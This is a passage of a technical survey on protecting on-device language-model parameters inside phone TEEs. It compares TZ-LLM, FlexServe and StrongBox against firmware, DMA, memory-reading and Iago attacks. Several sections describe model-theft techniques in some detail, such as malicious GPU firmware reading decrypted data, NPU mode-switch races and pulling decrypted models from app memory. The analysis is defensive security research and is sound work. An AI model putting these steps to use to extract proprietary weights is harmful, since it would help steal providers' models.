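The main difficulty for the model's provider is that phone makers choose the TEE's operating system. Wang and colleagues used an open-source version of Huawei's, but other manufacturers have their own. Once someone publishes a flaw in one of them, an owner who wants the model can look for a phone that never received the fix. In ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues describe, the provider uses a cryptographic key to check that a request comes from a genuine protected virtual machine on a genuine device before sending the model. A provider could extend this check to refuse phones with outdated TEE software. That would protect new deliveries against known flaws, but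 it could not recall models already stored on phones or detect a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

### MOLE: an attack from inside the GPU

Many accelerators contain a microcontroller, a small processor that runs software called firmware. Someone who says they trust the accelerator's hardware is usually trusting this firmware too.

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, presented at the CCS security conference in October 2025) examines whether an attacker who controls the ordinary operating system could replace the firmware of the microcontroller in Arm's Mali GPUs, and what the replacement could then reach. The microcontroller schedules work, allocates resources, and passes messages between the kernel and the rest of the GPU. The ordinary operating system supplies the firmware and loads it when the GPU starts.

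Their targets were GPU TEEs such as StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE, which let a GPU work on secret data while the attacker controls the kernel. These systems keep the TCB small by trusting only the code that seems to affect security. The data passes through the untrusted driver encrypted. The TEE then uses TrustZone or stage-2 page tables to block outside access to the memory holding the data, and decrypts it for the GPU. The data should therefore always be either encrypted or protected. TZ-LLM handles its parameters in the same order.

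Lu and colleagues tested the microcontroller in three experiments. First, they altered its firmware to write a recognisable number to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The write succeeded, so nothing had verified the firmware. They then had it write the same number to memory protected by a GPU TEE, and that write also succeeded. Finally, they made their code run whenever the GPU received a task, which let them act at the right moment.

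In the complete attack, the altered firmware waits until the TEE has decrypted the data and then reads it from protected memory. The read succeeds because the TEE is designed to give the GPU access to this memory and block everything else, and the microcontroller running the firmware is part of the GPU.

Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, puts the speed of the attack at over 40 MB per second and adds that an attacker can also change the results of an AI model. At 40 MB per second, copying the 7.9 GB of parameters in Llama-3-8B would take

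7,900 MB ÷ 40 MB/s ≈ 198 seconds,

or a little over three minutes. This is only an indication of scale, because Lu and colleagues attacked GPUs rather than TZ-LLM's NPU. TZ-LLM opens secure memory to the NPU only while a secure job is running, so a comparable attack would need three minutes of NPU time rather than three minutes on the clock. An attacker who can send as many prompts as they like could obtain that.

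Lu and colleagues also point to weaknesses in how the firmware reaches phones. Arm supplies it to vendors under confidentiality agreements, and outsiders cannot inspect it because its source code is secret. Some vendors post the files on GitHub, where a developer could mistake a convincing fake for the real firmware. Other GPU makers do more to protect firmware. NVIDIA verifies it with a separate security processor, and AMD does not allow modified firmware.

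### Verifying the firmware

The obvious remedy is to check the firmware's signature before the GPU runs it. In FAARM, the vendor signs each version of the firmware, and the untrusted driver passes the signed firmware to the Secure Monitor at EL3. The monitor verifies the signature, checks that the version number is higher than the last one it accepted, writes the firmware to the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory. The version check prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known flaws, and the lock prevents them from changing the firmware after the check.

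Hasan tested FAARM only in a software emulation on Google Colab, an online service for running code. The emulation rejected every altered or outdated firmware file, and checking and locking took 1.56 milliseconds on average. This shows that the verification logic works, but not that a real Mali GPU would let the Secure Monitor load and lock the firmware. Hasan acknowledges that FAARM needs testing on hardware. He also says that on hardware without a lock, a software lock cannot fully prevent tampering while the power goes off and on.

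The monitor saves the version number of each firmware it accepts and afterwards requires a higher one. Taken literally, this rule would make it reject the current firmware the next time the phone started. A working system would also have to accept an equal number.

Lu and colleagues see a more basic problem with this remedy. The check must run inside the GPU TEE, since an attacker controls everything outside it. But they count 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with 5,000 for a GPU TEE of the kind they attacked. Moving all that code inside would make the TCB thirteen times as large and defeat the purpose of the small design. FAARM would avoid most of this growth by moving only the check, the loading and the lock inside and leaving the driver outside. Whether so little code is enough depends on how the GPU handles resets and power changes, which cannot be determined from an emulation.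 A valid signature only proves where the firmware came from, so an attacker could still exploit a bug in the genuine version.

### Does MOLE apply to a phone's NPU?

On TZ-LLM's test board, the GPU is an untrusted device, and the TZASC blocks its access to the parameters regardless of what firmware it runs. An attack like MOLE would threaten TZ-LLM only if the attacker could run malicious firmware on the NPU.

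ASGARD provides the best evidence on this. Moon and colleagues had planned for accelerators whose firmware the hypervisor would need to reload, but found that Rockchip's NPU has no interface for loading firmware dynamically. An attacker who controls Linux on this chip therefore can't use MOLE's method of attack. This supports Wang and colleagues' trust in the NPU on their own board, though the NPU could still have other flaws.

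The finding doesn't carry over to other phones. Wang and colleagues say their design also suits Qualcomm's chips, and they confirmed that they could extract a similarly small driver from Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver, but the driver's size doesn't determine who checks the firmware. According to slides from HITCON, a security conference in Taiwan, researchers have looked for flaws in Samsung's Exynos NPU, Qualcomm's signal processor and the AI accelerator in Google's Pixel phones. Before moving TZ-LLM to such a chip, its developers would have to establish whether Linux supplies the accelerator's firmware, whether anything in the TEE verifies it, and whether Linux can replace it after startup. Hasan suggests FAARM's method could extend to NPUs, but he has not tested it on one.

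Trusting the NPU also means trusting that it retains no trace of the parameters when it returns to the REE. Moon and colleagues do not assume this, so ASGARD resets the NPU each time it switches between environments, which clears its registers, and never uses its optional internal memory. The reset takes negligible time on the Rockchip NPU. Wang and colleagues describe how TZ-LLM switches the NPU's registers, interrupts and memory access between the two environments, but they do not mention a reset. If parameters or activations remain in the NPU after a secure job, the next program to use it might be able to read them.

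## Reading the model from memory or flash storage

In a direct access attack, a program on the phone's CPU reads the model from memory or flash storage. The attacker does not use another device to fetch the data and does not have to deceive the TEE. Many models in ordinary apps have no effective defence against this attack.

### Theft from ordinary apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how many Android apps left their models exposed, using 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Its first tool, ModelXRay, unpacked each app and searched it for machine-learning libraries and files that looked like models. The tool then used each file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look, to estimate whether the model was encrypted. Encrypted files come very close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while most unencrypted models fell between 3.5 and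 7.5.

The tool found 1,468 apps that ran models on the device, and 602 of them (41%) did not encrypt their models. On Google Play, only 47 of 178 apps encrypted theirs. Anyone could copy an unencrypted model from the app's installation package without taking over a phone.

The second tool, ModelXtractor, ran apps with encrypted models on a phone the researchers controlled and searched the apps' memory for the decrypted copy. The slides for Sun and colleagues' talk report that it worked on 18 of 29 apps, or 62%, though the paper gives 66%. The researchers had picked apps with widely used models and a variety of machine-learning libraries, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general. Many developers license the same models from a few vendors, and the stolen models were found in 347 apps.

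Sun and colleagues reported the problem to 12 major vendors and received five replies. Two of the vendors that did not protect their models already knew how a leak could harm them but had no good solution.

These apps are now more than six years old, and most of the models in the study did jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Later research has still found weak protection. *DEMISTIFY*, a study of how attackers can steal and reuse models from apps, again found developers' protections insufficient. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine recovered the model that Google's SafetyCore service uses to detect nudity in images on Android phones from an unencrypted file.

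In July 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues surveyed attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices in *SoK*. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in security research. They consider model theft far from trivial because some developers use their own encryption methods and unusual machine-learning software. According to an earlier survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), also titled *SoK*, the attacker has to make the app run its model, which may require registering an account, and recognise the model's format in memory.

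These difficulties mainly hinder someone who wants to steal thousands of models automatically. An attacker who wants one valuable language model can spend weeks on a single app. Huang and colleagues also note that phones still lack widely adopted software for running models in a TEE, so most developers can't simply switch to a design like TZ-LLM.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Nayan and colleagues found that even traditional methods of file encryption are highly effective against large-scale theft from app packages, and Samsung and Apple offer developers tools for encrypting models. But an app has to decrypt the parameters to compute with them, so an attacker who controls the kernel can read the plaintext in memory while the model is in use.

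The attacker therefore doesn't have to break the cipher or find the key, although Nayan and colleagues note that some apps ship the key in the same package. Extra layers of encryption don't help, because the app has to remove all of them before it can run the model. ModelXtractor recovered models under three layers of encryption.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because a program can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but according to Wang and colleagues, it is far too slow for a phone. Obfuscation, which hides a model's structure or transforms its parameters, has the same weakness as file encryption, because the app still has to produce the right answers. Huang and colleagues cite one such tool, DynaMO, which still let an attacker extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%.

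### From flash to secure memory and back

A parameter passes through five states in TZ-LLM.

| State | Can the REE read it? | What protects the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext in flash | Yes | Encryption |
| Ciphertext in newly allocated memory | Yes | Encryption |
| Ciphertext in secure memory | No | Encryption and the TZASC |
| Plaintext in secure memory | No | The TZASC, and the TEE's page tables against other TAs |
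| Cleared memory, returned to Linux | Yes | Nothing is left to protect |

The LLM TA makes two calls to the TEE's operating system for each block of memory. The first, *extend_allocated*, gets the block from Linux and leaves it accessible to the REE for loading. The second, *extend_protected*, removes the REE's access and adds the block to the LLM TA's page tables.

An attacker can copy the ciphertext between the two calls, but this gives them nothing they couldn't get from flash. They can also mount an Iago attack by altering the ciphertext or giving the TEE a false memory address.

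The second call adds a safeguard that Wang and colleagues don't mention. The LLM TA cannot write to the block until *extend_protected* maps it in the TA's page tables, so a bug that made the TA start decrypting too early would cause a fault instead of putting plaintext parameters in the open block.

FlexServe (Wu et al.) also decrypts the parameters only after protecting the memory, but it protects that memory with stage-2 page tables instead of the TZASC.

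### The keys

TZ-LLM encrypts the parameters with a model key. It stores this key in flash too, encrypted with a hardware-protected TEE key. Only the TEE's operating system can decrypt the model key, and it allows only the LLM TA to use that key. An attacker who copies everything in flash cannot decrypt the model or its key without the TEE key.

Using two keys could also make distribution easier. If every phone has its own TEE key, the provider can encrypt the multi-gigabyte model file once for all customers. Only the model key, which is a few bytes long, needs to be encrypted separately for each phone. An attacker who copied the encrypted file and encrypted model key to another phone, which has a different TEE key, could not use them there.

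Wang and colleagues don't say whether TEE keys differ between phones, or how the model key reaches a phone. If the model key ever passed through the REE unencrypted, an attacker could record it and decrypt the model file on any computer. Offline Model Guard, an older system that Huang and colleagues describe, checks that the protected environment on the phone is genuine before sending it the encrypted model. TZ-LLM would need a similar check before its provider sent the model key.

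### What keeps other trusted applications out

The TZASC prevents the REE from reading the decrypted parameters, but it cannot block another TA. All TAs run on cores in the secure state, so their memory accesses carry the same secure mark as those of the LLM TA. Only the TEE's operating system, which gives each TA a separate address space, prevents a malicious TA from reading the parameters.

That separation would be of little use if the malicious TA could get the model key, since it could then decrypt the file from flash itself. The operating system therefore has to verify which program is the real LLM TA. Otherwise an attacker could install a TA under the same name and request the key.

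In FlexServe, the device vendor signs the program that runs the model, and the TEE's operating system verifies the signature before starting the program. Wang and colleagues say that secure boot can guarantee the integrity of the LLM trusted application, but they do not describe how the operating system identifies the application when it requests the key.

### Clearing memory before Linux gets it back

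When a program frees memory, the data usually stays there until another program overwrites it. In 12 of the 18 cases where Sun and colleagues extracted a model with ModelXtractor, the decrypted model was in a buffer that the app had already freed.

The LLM TA returns memory with a third call, *shrink*. The TEE's operating system removes the block from the LLM TA's page tables, shrinks the TZASC region, and notifies the driver in the REE, which gives the block back to Linux. Wang and colleagues say that the operating system clears all sensitive data "before releasing the memory", but they don't make clear whether that means before it shrinks the TZASC region. The clearing has to come first, because a compromised Linux kernel can read the block as soon as the region shrinks.

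The paper does not discuss the processor's caches, which complicate erasing the parameters. When the secure operating system overwrites the parameters with zeros, the zeros may stay in a cache for a while before reaching main memory. The secure mark works like part of the address, so Linux's non-secure reads would not find the cached zeros. They would go to main memory instead, which might still hold the old parameters. The secure operating system has to force the zeros out to main memory before it opens the region to Linux.

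Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues discuss what happens if the phone restarts while the parameters are in memory. Main memory can keep its contents through a quick restart, but the phone's firmware has to set up the TZASC again. A phone's owner can restart it at any time without touching the memory chips, which would be a physical attack.

TZ-LLM's secure region grows while the phone is running, so after a restart the firmware may have no record of where the region ended. Before starting Linux, the firmware could still protect the parameters by clearing the whole area that Linux sets aside for the region. This would be harder in FlexServe, where a protected page can be almost anywhere in memory, so the firmware would probably have to clear nearly all of it.

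### Parameters kept between requests

In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues had TZ-LLM keep the earliest layers' parameters, 20% of the total, in memory between requests. For Llama-3-8B, this leaves about 1.6 GB of parameters in memory as plaintext.

This doesn't make direct access any easier, because the TZASC blocks the REE whether or not the LLM TA is running. Linux can request the memory back at any time, but if the operating system clears it properly, an attacker who makes this request will read only zeros, and the next answer will start more slowly.

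Caching gives an attacker more time to exploit a flaw in the TEE's operating system while parameters are in memory. But an attacker who succeeded could also decrypt the model file, so emptying the cache would not protect the model. The extra time matters more for attacks on the memory chips.

Caching is one reason Wang and colleagues chose the TZASC over stage-2 page tables. When a stage-2 table hides memory in small pages, the processor does extra work to translate ordinary apps' addresses. On their test board, this slowed the programs in the Geekbench benchmark by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most. A phone could turn off stage-2 translation while the model is idle, but it would first have to clear the cached parameters, which would otherwise lose their protection.

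FlexServe turns it off only after the secure world has released all of its protected memory and the NPU. This avoids a slowdown that Wu and colleagues measured at 2.46% on average with a different benchmark, SPEC CPU. The slowdown remains while FlexServe keeps any layers in memory for the next request.

### FlexServe's delayed clearing

FlexServe can also delay clearing a page after the secure world releases it. Linux often overwrites a page as soon as it allocates the page to a program, so clearing it beforehand would be wasted work. The Flex-Monitor, FlexServe's trusted program beneath the operating system, leaves the old data in the page but keeps the page inaccessible to Linux. To reuse the page, Linux must send a request to the Flex-Monitor, which overwrites the page with the new data Linux supplies, or clears it if there is none, and makes it accessible again.

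This helps FlexServe return 8 GB of memory in about 80 milliseconds, compared with 733 milliseconds for a system that allocates contiguous memory and clears all of it at once. But unlike in TZ-LLM, Linux can then officially own a page that still contains plaintext parameters. Only the missing entry in the stage-2 page table stops Linux from reading the page.

FlexServe might turn stage-2 protection off before all the protected pages have been cleared. Wu and colleagues say that it turns the protection off once all the protected memory has been "fully released", but they don't say whether pages still waiting to be cleared count as released. If those pages count, a compromised kernel could read their contents without attacking the Flex-Monitor.

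The Flex-Monitor could prevent this by clearing all the remaining pages before it turns the protection off, or by leaving the protection on until Linux has reused them. Clearing them would take at most about as much time as FlexServe saved by delaying the work. If the Flex-Monitor cleared them while the phone was idle, the user would probably not notice.

### The saved start-up state

TZ-LLM saves a copy of the LLM TA's working state in flash, which avoids 2.3 seconds of setup for each request. The copy includes information about the model's structure, but the parameters are in a separate file. If the model is based on a well-known public one, most of this structural information is already public.

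Wang and colleagues mention the time needed to decrypt this copy, so it is encrypted, but they don't say with which key. The encryption could matter because a saved working state contains whatever was in the program's memory at the time. If the LLM TA had already loaded the model key, the copy would contain the key too. The safest approach is to save the state before the LLM TA requests the key.

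An attacker could also try to replace the saved state with an altered one to take control of the LLM TA. Encryption alone does not reliably prevent this, so the LLM TA has to verify the saved state before using it, as it does with the model file.

### KV cache pages in flash

FlexServe keeps the KV cache from earlier requests, which for Qwen3-8B reaches about a gigabyte after 7,000 tokens. When Linux needs memory, FlexServe encrypts pages and moves them to flash, starting with the least recently used.

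An attacker who controls Linux can copy these pages and keep the copies indefinitely, even after FlexServe deletes the originals. The user's conversations therefore stay private only as long as the encryption key stays secret. Wu and colleagues don't describe the key. If FlexServe used a permanent one, an attacker who broke into the TEE a year later could decrypt every page they had saved.

FlexServe could avoid this by generating a new random key each time the phone starts and keeping it only in secure memory. Once the key was gone, the attacker couldn't decrypt the copies. The user would lose the saved cache at every restart, but FlexServe could rebuild it by processing the conversation again. This wouldn't work for the parameters, because the phone has to be able to decrypt the model file after every restart.

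## Malicious DMA by peripherals and the NPU

A device that can read secure memory can expose the parameters even if the CPU is blocked from reading them. An attacker who controls Linux also controls its drivers, so they can give a device any memory address. For example, they could tell the storage controller to save data from an address in secure memory to a file. If nothing blocked the transfer, the attacker could then open the file and read the parameters. Page tables would not prevent this because they restrict programs on the CPU, and no program would have accessed secure memory.

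Gal Beniamini of Google's Project Zero security team described a DMA attack on Android phones in *Over The Air* (2017). An attacker who had taken over a phone's Broadcom Wi-Fi chip by radio could use the chip's access to main memory to take control of the kernel, without a flaw in the kernel itself. MOLE, the firmware attack on Mali GPUs, also used a device's own access to memory. Unlike Beniamini's attacker, the attacker in TZ-LLM's threat model already controls the kernel and wants to use a device to reach memory that the kernel cannot.

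The Wi-Fi chip and the storage controller never need the decrypted parameters, so a system can always refuse them access. The NPU, however, must read the parameters to run the model, so an attacker could try to use it as a "confused deputy", a program or device that has access the attacker lacks and can be tricked into using that access on the attacker's behalf.

### Devices that never need the parameters

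TZ-LLM uses the TZASC to keep these devices out. *StrongBox*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the TZASC gives each untrusted device an identity number. When a device tries to read or write an address, the TZASC checks whether that device may do so in that region. Read and write permissions are separate.

The TZASC checks requests at the entrance to main memory, so the check applies whatever the attacker wrote to the device's registers and whether or not the device has an SMMU. Even a device that translates addresses itself, such as the Mali GPU, is subject to it. Because the TZASC checks each request as it arrives, it can also stop a transfer that is already under way. If the secure region grows to cover a newly loaded block while the storage controller is still writing to it, the TZASC can block the remaining writes.

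Wang and colleagues say that the TZASC rejects all untrusted devices, whether TrustZone classes them as secure or non-secure. A fingerprint reader, for instance, may be a secure device, but it does not need to read a language model. Without this block, an attacker who took over the TA that drives the reader could use the reader's DMA to get around the separation between TAs.

Secure devices are harder to block than non-secure ones because their requests can carry the same secure mark as requests from the TEE's processor cores, which must be able to read the parameters. The identity numbers that Deng and colleagues describe are for non-secure access, as their full name, Non-Secure Access Identity, indicates. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the TZASC on their board distinguishes a secure device from a secure core. Anyone moving the design to another chip would need to check that its controller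 can tell them apart.

### Switching the NPU to secure mode

TZ-LLM's NPU has two modes. In non-secure mode, Linux can use the NPU, but the TZASC blocks the NPU from accessing secure memory. In secure mode, only the TEE can use the NPU.

The driver in the TEE switches the NPU to secure mode in three steps:

1. It sets the TZPC to close the NPU's control registers to the REE, and sets the interrupt controller to send the NPU's interrupts to the TEE.
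2. It waits for any non-secure job that is still running to finish.
3. It sets the TZASC to give the NPU access to secure memory.

The second step is necessary because the TEE cannot trust Linux to hand over an idle NPU. A compromised Linux driver can start a long job and then hand over the NPU while the job is running. The attacker can write the job to do harmless work at first and only later try to copy parameters to memory that Linux can read.

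The following timeline, with times invented for illustration, shows what would happen with such a job. Some parameters are already decrypted in secure memory, and the attacker's job lasts 10 milliseconds.

| Time | Correct order | Access granted before the wait | Registers left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The attacker's job starts | The attacker's job starts | The attacker's job starts |
| 2 ms | The TEE driver closes the registers and waits | The TEE driver closes the registers, grants access and waits | The TEE driver waits |
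| 9 ms | The job tries to read the parameters and the TZASC blocks it | The job copies the parameters to open memory | The job tries to read the parameters and the TZASC blocks it |
| 10 ms | The job ends and the NPU is idle | The job ends, but the parameters have leaked | The job ends and the NPU is idle |
| 10.1 ms | The attacker cannot start another job | The attacker cannot start another job | The attacker starts another job |
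| 10.2 ms | The TEE driver grants access and starts the secure job | The TEE driver starts the secure job | The TEE driver grants access, and the attacker's new job copies the parameters |

In the last column, the TEE driver waited for the NPU to become idle, but the attacker could start another job immediately afterwards. Closing the registers first prevents this. If the registers stayed open, the attacker could also later change the address to which the secure job writes its output.

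Even a brief leak at each switch would be serious, because an inference involves many switches. Llama-3-8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers and one more at the output, so producing a token takes 225 multiplications by weight matrices. Suppose that each multiplication is a separate secure job and that the attacker copies 1 MB at every switch. They could copy all 7.9 GB in

7,900 ÷ 225 ≈ 35 tokens,

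which is less than a typical answer.

The TEE driver has to wait for jobs queued inside the NPU as well as the one it is running. Otherwise the NPU could start one of the attacker's queued jobs after the driver had granted it access to the parameters. The attacker could also submit a job that never finishes. The driver would then wait forever and the model would not run, but the NPU would never gain access to the parameters.

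Wang and colleagues give the order of steps only for entering secure mode. When the NPU leaves secure mode, the TEE driver should reverse the steps, first removing the NPU's access to secure memory and then opening its registers to Linux. If the driver opened the registers first, the attacker could start a job while the NPU still had access to secure memory.

The switch also has to be fast. A simpler design would put a complete NPU driver in each environment and detach the NPU from one before attaching it to the other. On the Rockchip NPU this takes 32 milliseconds, mostly to set up power management and register the device with Linux again. At 225 switches per token, it would add more than seven seconds to every token. TZ-LLM leaves this setup in place and changes only which environment has access. Wang and colleagues found that sharing the NPU this way took up 1.6% to 2.7% of the time to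 the first token and 2.3% to 5.7% of the decoding time. When they ran an image-recognition program alongside the language model, the program slowed down by at most 3.8% more than when both shared the NPU within Linux.

### What the NPU can reach during a secure job

In secure mode, the NPU takes instructions only from the TEE driver. To limit the damage from any bug in that driver, the TEE's operating system confines the NPU to the memory regions that hold its own job data.

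The TZASC grants access to whole regions, so this works only if the job's data is in different regions from everything else. Wang and colleagues place the KV cache and the activations in the same region as the LLM TA's other data, which includes its libraries. If the NPU can write anywhere in that region, a faulty job could alter the LLM TA's code. The NPU's page tables could prevent this by leaving out the pages that hold the libraries, but the TEE driver would have to set them up correctly.

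### The case against stage-2 page tables

Stage-2 page tables don't need contiguous memory, which Linux is slow to supply. Wang and colleagues nevertheless give two reasons for not using them.

Stage-2 tables control which memory programs on the CPU can access, but they don't restrict devices. A trusted monitor would have to either intercept every change to the SMMU's configuration and remove the protected pages from the devices' tables, or intercept every command to a device and check the addresses in it. Wang and colleagues object that both approaches slow down Linux and add code at a high privilege level.

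The second reason is that stage-2 tables slow down ordinary apps. The processor caches recent address translations, but when a translation isn't cached, it has to use both sets of tables. The operating system's tables are stored at intermediate addresses, so the processor has to translate an address through the stage-2 table before it reads each level of them. If both sets have four levels, a lookup can take 24 memory reads instead of four. This explains the Geekbench slowdown noted earlier, 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most. Larger pages reduce the slowdown, but once Linux has released gigabytes of scattered memory for a model, most of the stage-2 table has to use 4 KB pages.

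Allocating contiguous memory also slows apps, because Linux has to move other data out of the way. In a worst-case test in which TZ-LLM repeatedly allocated and released all its memory, this slowed Geekbench by up to 6.7%, compared with running a model that was already in memory. Wang and colleagues argue that this is preferable to using stage-2 tables because the slowdown occurs only during prefill, whereas stage-2 tables slow apps for as long as they protect any memory.

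### StrongBox: page tables for Linux, the TZASC for devices

StrongBox, which Deng and colleagues presented in 2022, uses both stage-2 tables and the TZASC to protect work on a GPU. The tables block Linux from accessing individual pages, and the TZASC blocks device DMA to the region that contains them, so the design doesn't require the SMMU.

StrongBox changes memory access permissions as the work proceeds. While a secure task runs, the GPU can read the task's memory, but Linux and the other devices cannot. If plaintext data has to stay in memory for the next task, StrongBox blocks the GPU too until that task is ready. It also prevents devices from writing to the GPU's page tables throughout this work, because an attacker who changed them could redirect secret data to unprotected memory.

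StrongBox also blocks access to the GPU's registers before checking for hidden tasks, for the same reason as TZ-LLM. If it finds one, it terminates the application, whereas TZ-LLM waits for the job to finish.

StrongBox still needs a contiguous region for the TZASC to protect. It reserved 264 MB on a board with 8 GB of memory, which was enough for image classifiers and other small tasks. Llama-3-8B would need about 30 times as much, and reserving that would bring back the problem that TZ-LLM's growing region solves. StrongBox's overhead was between 4.70% and 15.26% on six general GPU benchmarks and reached 19.67% on MobileNet, an image classifier.

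### FlexServe: page tables for Linux and the SMMU for devices

FlexServe describes TZ-LLM as concurrent work and doesn't respond directly to its argument about DMA. FlexServe's Flex-Monitor intercepts changes to the SMMU's configuration, which is the first of the two approaches that TZ-LLM objects to.

The SMMU has registers that hold the addresses of the devices' translation tables. The Flex-Monitor removes these registers from Linux's stage-2 table, so any attempt by Linux to change them goes to the monitor first. The monitor can then find the translation tables and remove the protected pages from them. It also hides the tables from Linux, because an attacker could otherwise add the protected pages back to them without changing the registers.

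Wu and colleagues expect the interception to add little overhead because Linux rarely changes these registers. However, Linux changes the tables much more often, since drivers add and remove memory as they start and finish transfers. If Linux cannot write to the tables, the monitor has to make these changes for it. Wu and colleagues found almost no difference in the time taken to set up the NPU's table for 8 GB of memory, but they didn't report a test with heavy storage or network use. They measured the slowdown of ordinary programs with SPEC CPU, which mainly tests the processor and memory.

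The protection also depends on every device being behind an SMMU. TrustZone treats FlexServe's protected pages as ordinary non-secure memory, so the TZASC does not block devices from them. Hu and colleagues report that most production devices leave the SMMU off for the Mali GPU. On such a phone, an attacker who controlled Linux could use the GPU to read the model. A manufacturer could prevent this by turning on the SMMU, or by having the Flex-Monitor control the GPU's own page tables as well.

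### How FlexServe protects the NPU

FlexServe's NPU also switches between two modes. In protected mode, the Flex-Monitor removes the NPU's registers from Linux's stage-2 table, then runs Linux's own NPU driver in a sandbox. The sandbox has a separate stage-2 table that maps the driver and the registers. Linux cannot change the driver while it is in the sandbox.

In protected mode, the Flex-Monitor also changes the NPU's SMMU table so that the NPU can access only protected pages. This is a useful second line of defence, because even a malicious job then cannot copy the parameters to memory that Linux can read. TZ-LLM's security analysis relies mainly on the fact that only the TEE driver can choose a job's output address. The paper also says that the TZASC blocks the NPU from all regions other than those the job needs. If the blocked regions include ordinary memory, TZ-LLM has the same second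 defence.

Wu and colleagues don't mention waiting for a running job to finish before the switch. Skipping the wait would be less dangerous than in TZ-LLM, because a job that was still running would lose access to unprotected memory as it gained access to the parameters. It could still overwrite data in protected memory. It might also keep some parameters inside the NPU and write them out after the NPU returned to Linux.

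The sandbox may also be vulnerable when the NPU returns to unprotected mode, because Linux can then access the driver's code and data again. An attacker who controls the kernel might alter the driver and wait for the Flex-Monitor to put it back in the sandbox. Wu and colleagues argue that leftover driver data is harmless because starting an NPU task does not depend on earlier state, but this argument does not cover altered code. The monitor could verify the code each time or never let Linux write to it. Otherwise, keeping the parameters secret depends heavily on the NPU being unable to write to open memory.

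### Turning FlexServe's protection off

FlexServe turns off stage-2 translation while no model is in use, to avoid slowing down apps. But the part of the Flex-Monitor that runs at EL2 is in ordinary memory, so a compromised kernel can change it while stage-2 translation is off.

The part that runs at EL3 remains protected in TrustZone's secure memory. Before turning off stage-2 translation, it computes a hash of the EL2 part, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code or data, and stores the hash in secure memory. When the next request arrives, it turns stage-2 translation back on and checks the EL2 part, including the stage-2 table, against the hash. The EL2 part contains no secrets, so the attacker gains nothing by reading it.

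The EL3 part has to restore protection of the monitor's memory, against devices as well as the CPU, before computing the hash. Otherwise, the attacker could use either one to alter the monitor after the check.

The hash cannot reliably protect Linux's SMMU tables, because Linux can legitimately change them while protection is off. The Flex-Monitor must therefore inspect these tables again before it allows any parameters into memory. It must also clear the SMMU's cache of recent translations, which might otherwise let a device reach a page that the monitor has just removed from its table.

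### What the two designs cost

Wu and colleagues measured FlexServe's main operations on a board with the same type of processor as TZ-LLM's. They compared its memory allocation with Linux's contiguous allocator.

| Operation | FlexServe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate 8 GB | 569 ms | 6,441 ms |
| Set up the NPU's SMMU table for 8 GB | 435 ms | 430 ms |
| Start an NPU task | 1.28 ms | 1.26 ms |
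| Switch the NPU's mode | 0.21 ms | |
| Turn on stage-2 translation | 0.13 ms | |
| Check the monitor's hash | 2.83 ms | |

Checking and restoring protection adds only about 3 milliseconds to a request. This answers much of the objection that stage-2 tables slow apps all the time, at least while no model is in memory. FlexServe took 4.41% longer on average to produce its first token than an unprotected system, and generated later tokens 3.01% more slowly.

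The largest difference is in allocation, although Wang and colleagues measured faster contiguous allocation than Wu and colleagues did. They reached 3.8 GB per second with four threads on a heavily loaded board. At that rate, allocating 8 GB would take about 2.1 seconds, and FlexServe would be nearly four times as fast rather than eleven. TZ-LLM also overlaps much of this allocation time with computation.

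The two groups also disagree about how much contiguous allocation harms other apps. Wu and colleagues ran SQLite, a database program, while 8 GB was being allocated. Its response time rose to as much as 3.27 times normal with contiguous allocation, compared with 1.31 times with FlexServe. The result for contiguous allocation is far worse than the 6.7% that Wang and colleagues found with Geekbench. The SQLite test constantly read from a large set of data in memory, so it was especially sensitive to Linux moving memory around. The effect on a phone's user would probably be somewhere between the two, depending on the app.

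| | TZ-LLM | StrongBox | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Linux out with | TZASC | Stage-2 tables | Stage-2 tables |
| Keeps devices out with | TZASC | TZASC | SMMU tables |
| Trusted code added for isolation | 112 lines in the TEE's operating system and about 1,000 in a user-mode NPU driver | 1,366 lines, mainly in the Secure Monitor | About 4,500 lines at EL2 and EL3, plus Linux's NPU driver in its sandbox |

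The privilege of this code matters as much as its length. TZ-LLM's NPU driver runs in user mode, while part of FlexServe's Flex-Monitor runs at EL3, where a flaw could expose everything on the phone. However, FlexServe has an advantage in its inference program, which has only 3,300 lines and is much smaller than the llama.cpp that TZ-LLM uses.

For DMA alone, TZ-LLM's approach is easier to verify. The same controller checks requests from the CPU and from devices, and a reviewer has to examine only a few region settings. FlexServe has to keep the stage-2 table and every device's SMMU table consistent as pages move in and out of protection, and a single protected page left in one device's table would be enough for a leak.

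Newer Arm hardware could use the Granule Protection Check to protect scattered, page-sized blocks of memory, including from access by devices. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes CAGE, a later GPU system that uses this check and gives the GPU its own set of permissions. CAGE was between 1.96% and 13.16% faster than StrongBox on the same six benchmarks, mainly because it needs less encryption. Deng and colleagues also suggested using the check in place of stage-2 tables. This would remove the need for contiguous memory, but a system would still have to wait for the attacker's last job to finish before giving the accelerator access to the model.

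## Iago attacks: false answers from the untrusted operating system

In an Iago attack, the untrusted operating system gives trusted code a false answer that leads the code to undermine its own security. In an Iago attack on TZ-LLM, the LLM TA reads the parameters, as it is allowed to, and the false answer causes it to put them where the attacker can get them without reaching secure memory. The TZASC can block a direct access or DMA attack, in which an unauthorized processor core or device tries to read the parameters, but it cannot distinguish an Iago attack from the LLM TA's normal work.

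The term comes from Checkoway and Shacham's *Iago Attacks*, presented at the ASPLOS conference in March 2013 after a technical report in July 2012. Iago is the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, who ruins Othello just by talking to him. The paper examined systems such as Overshadow, in which a hypervisor hides an ordinary program's memory from an untrusted kernel. The program must still use system calls to request memory, files and other services from the kernel, which can return any answer.

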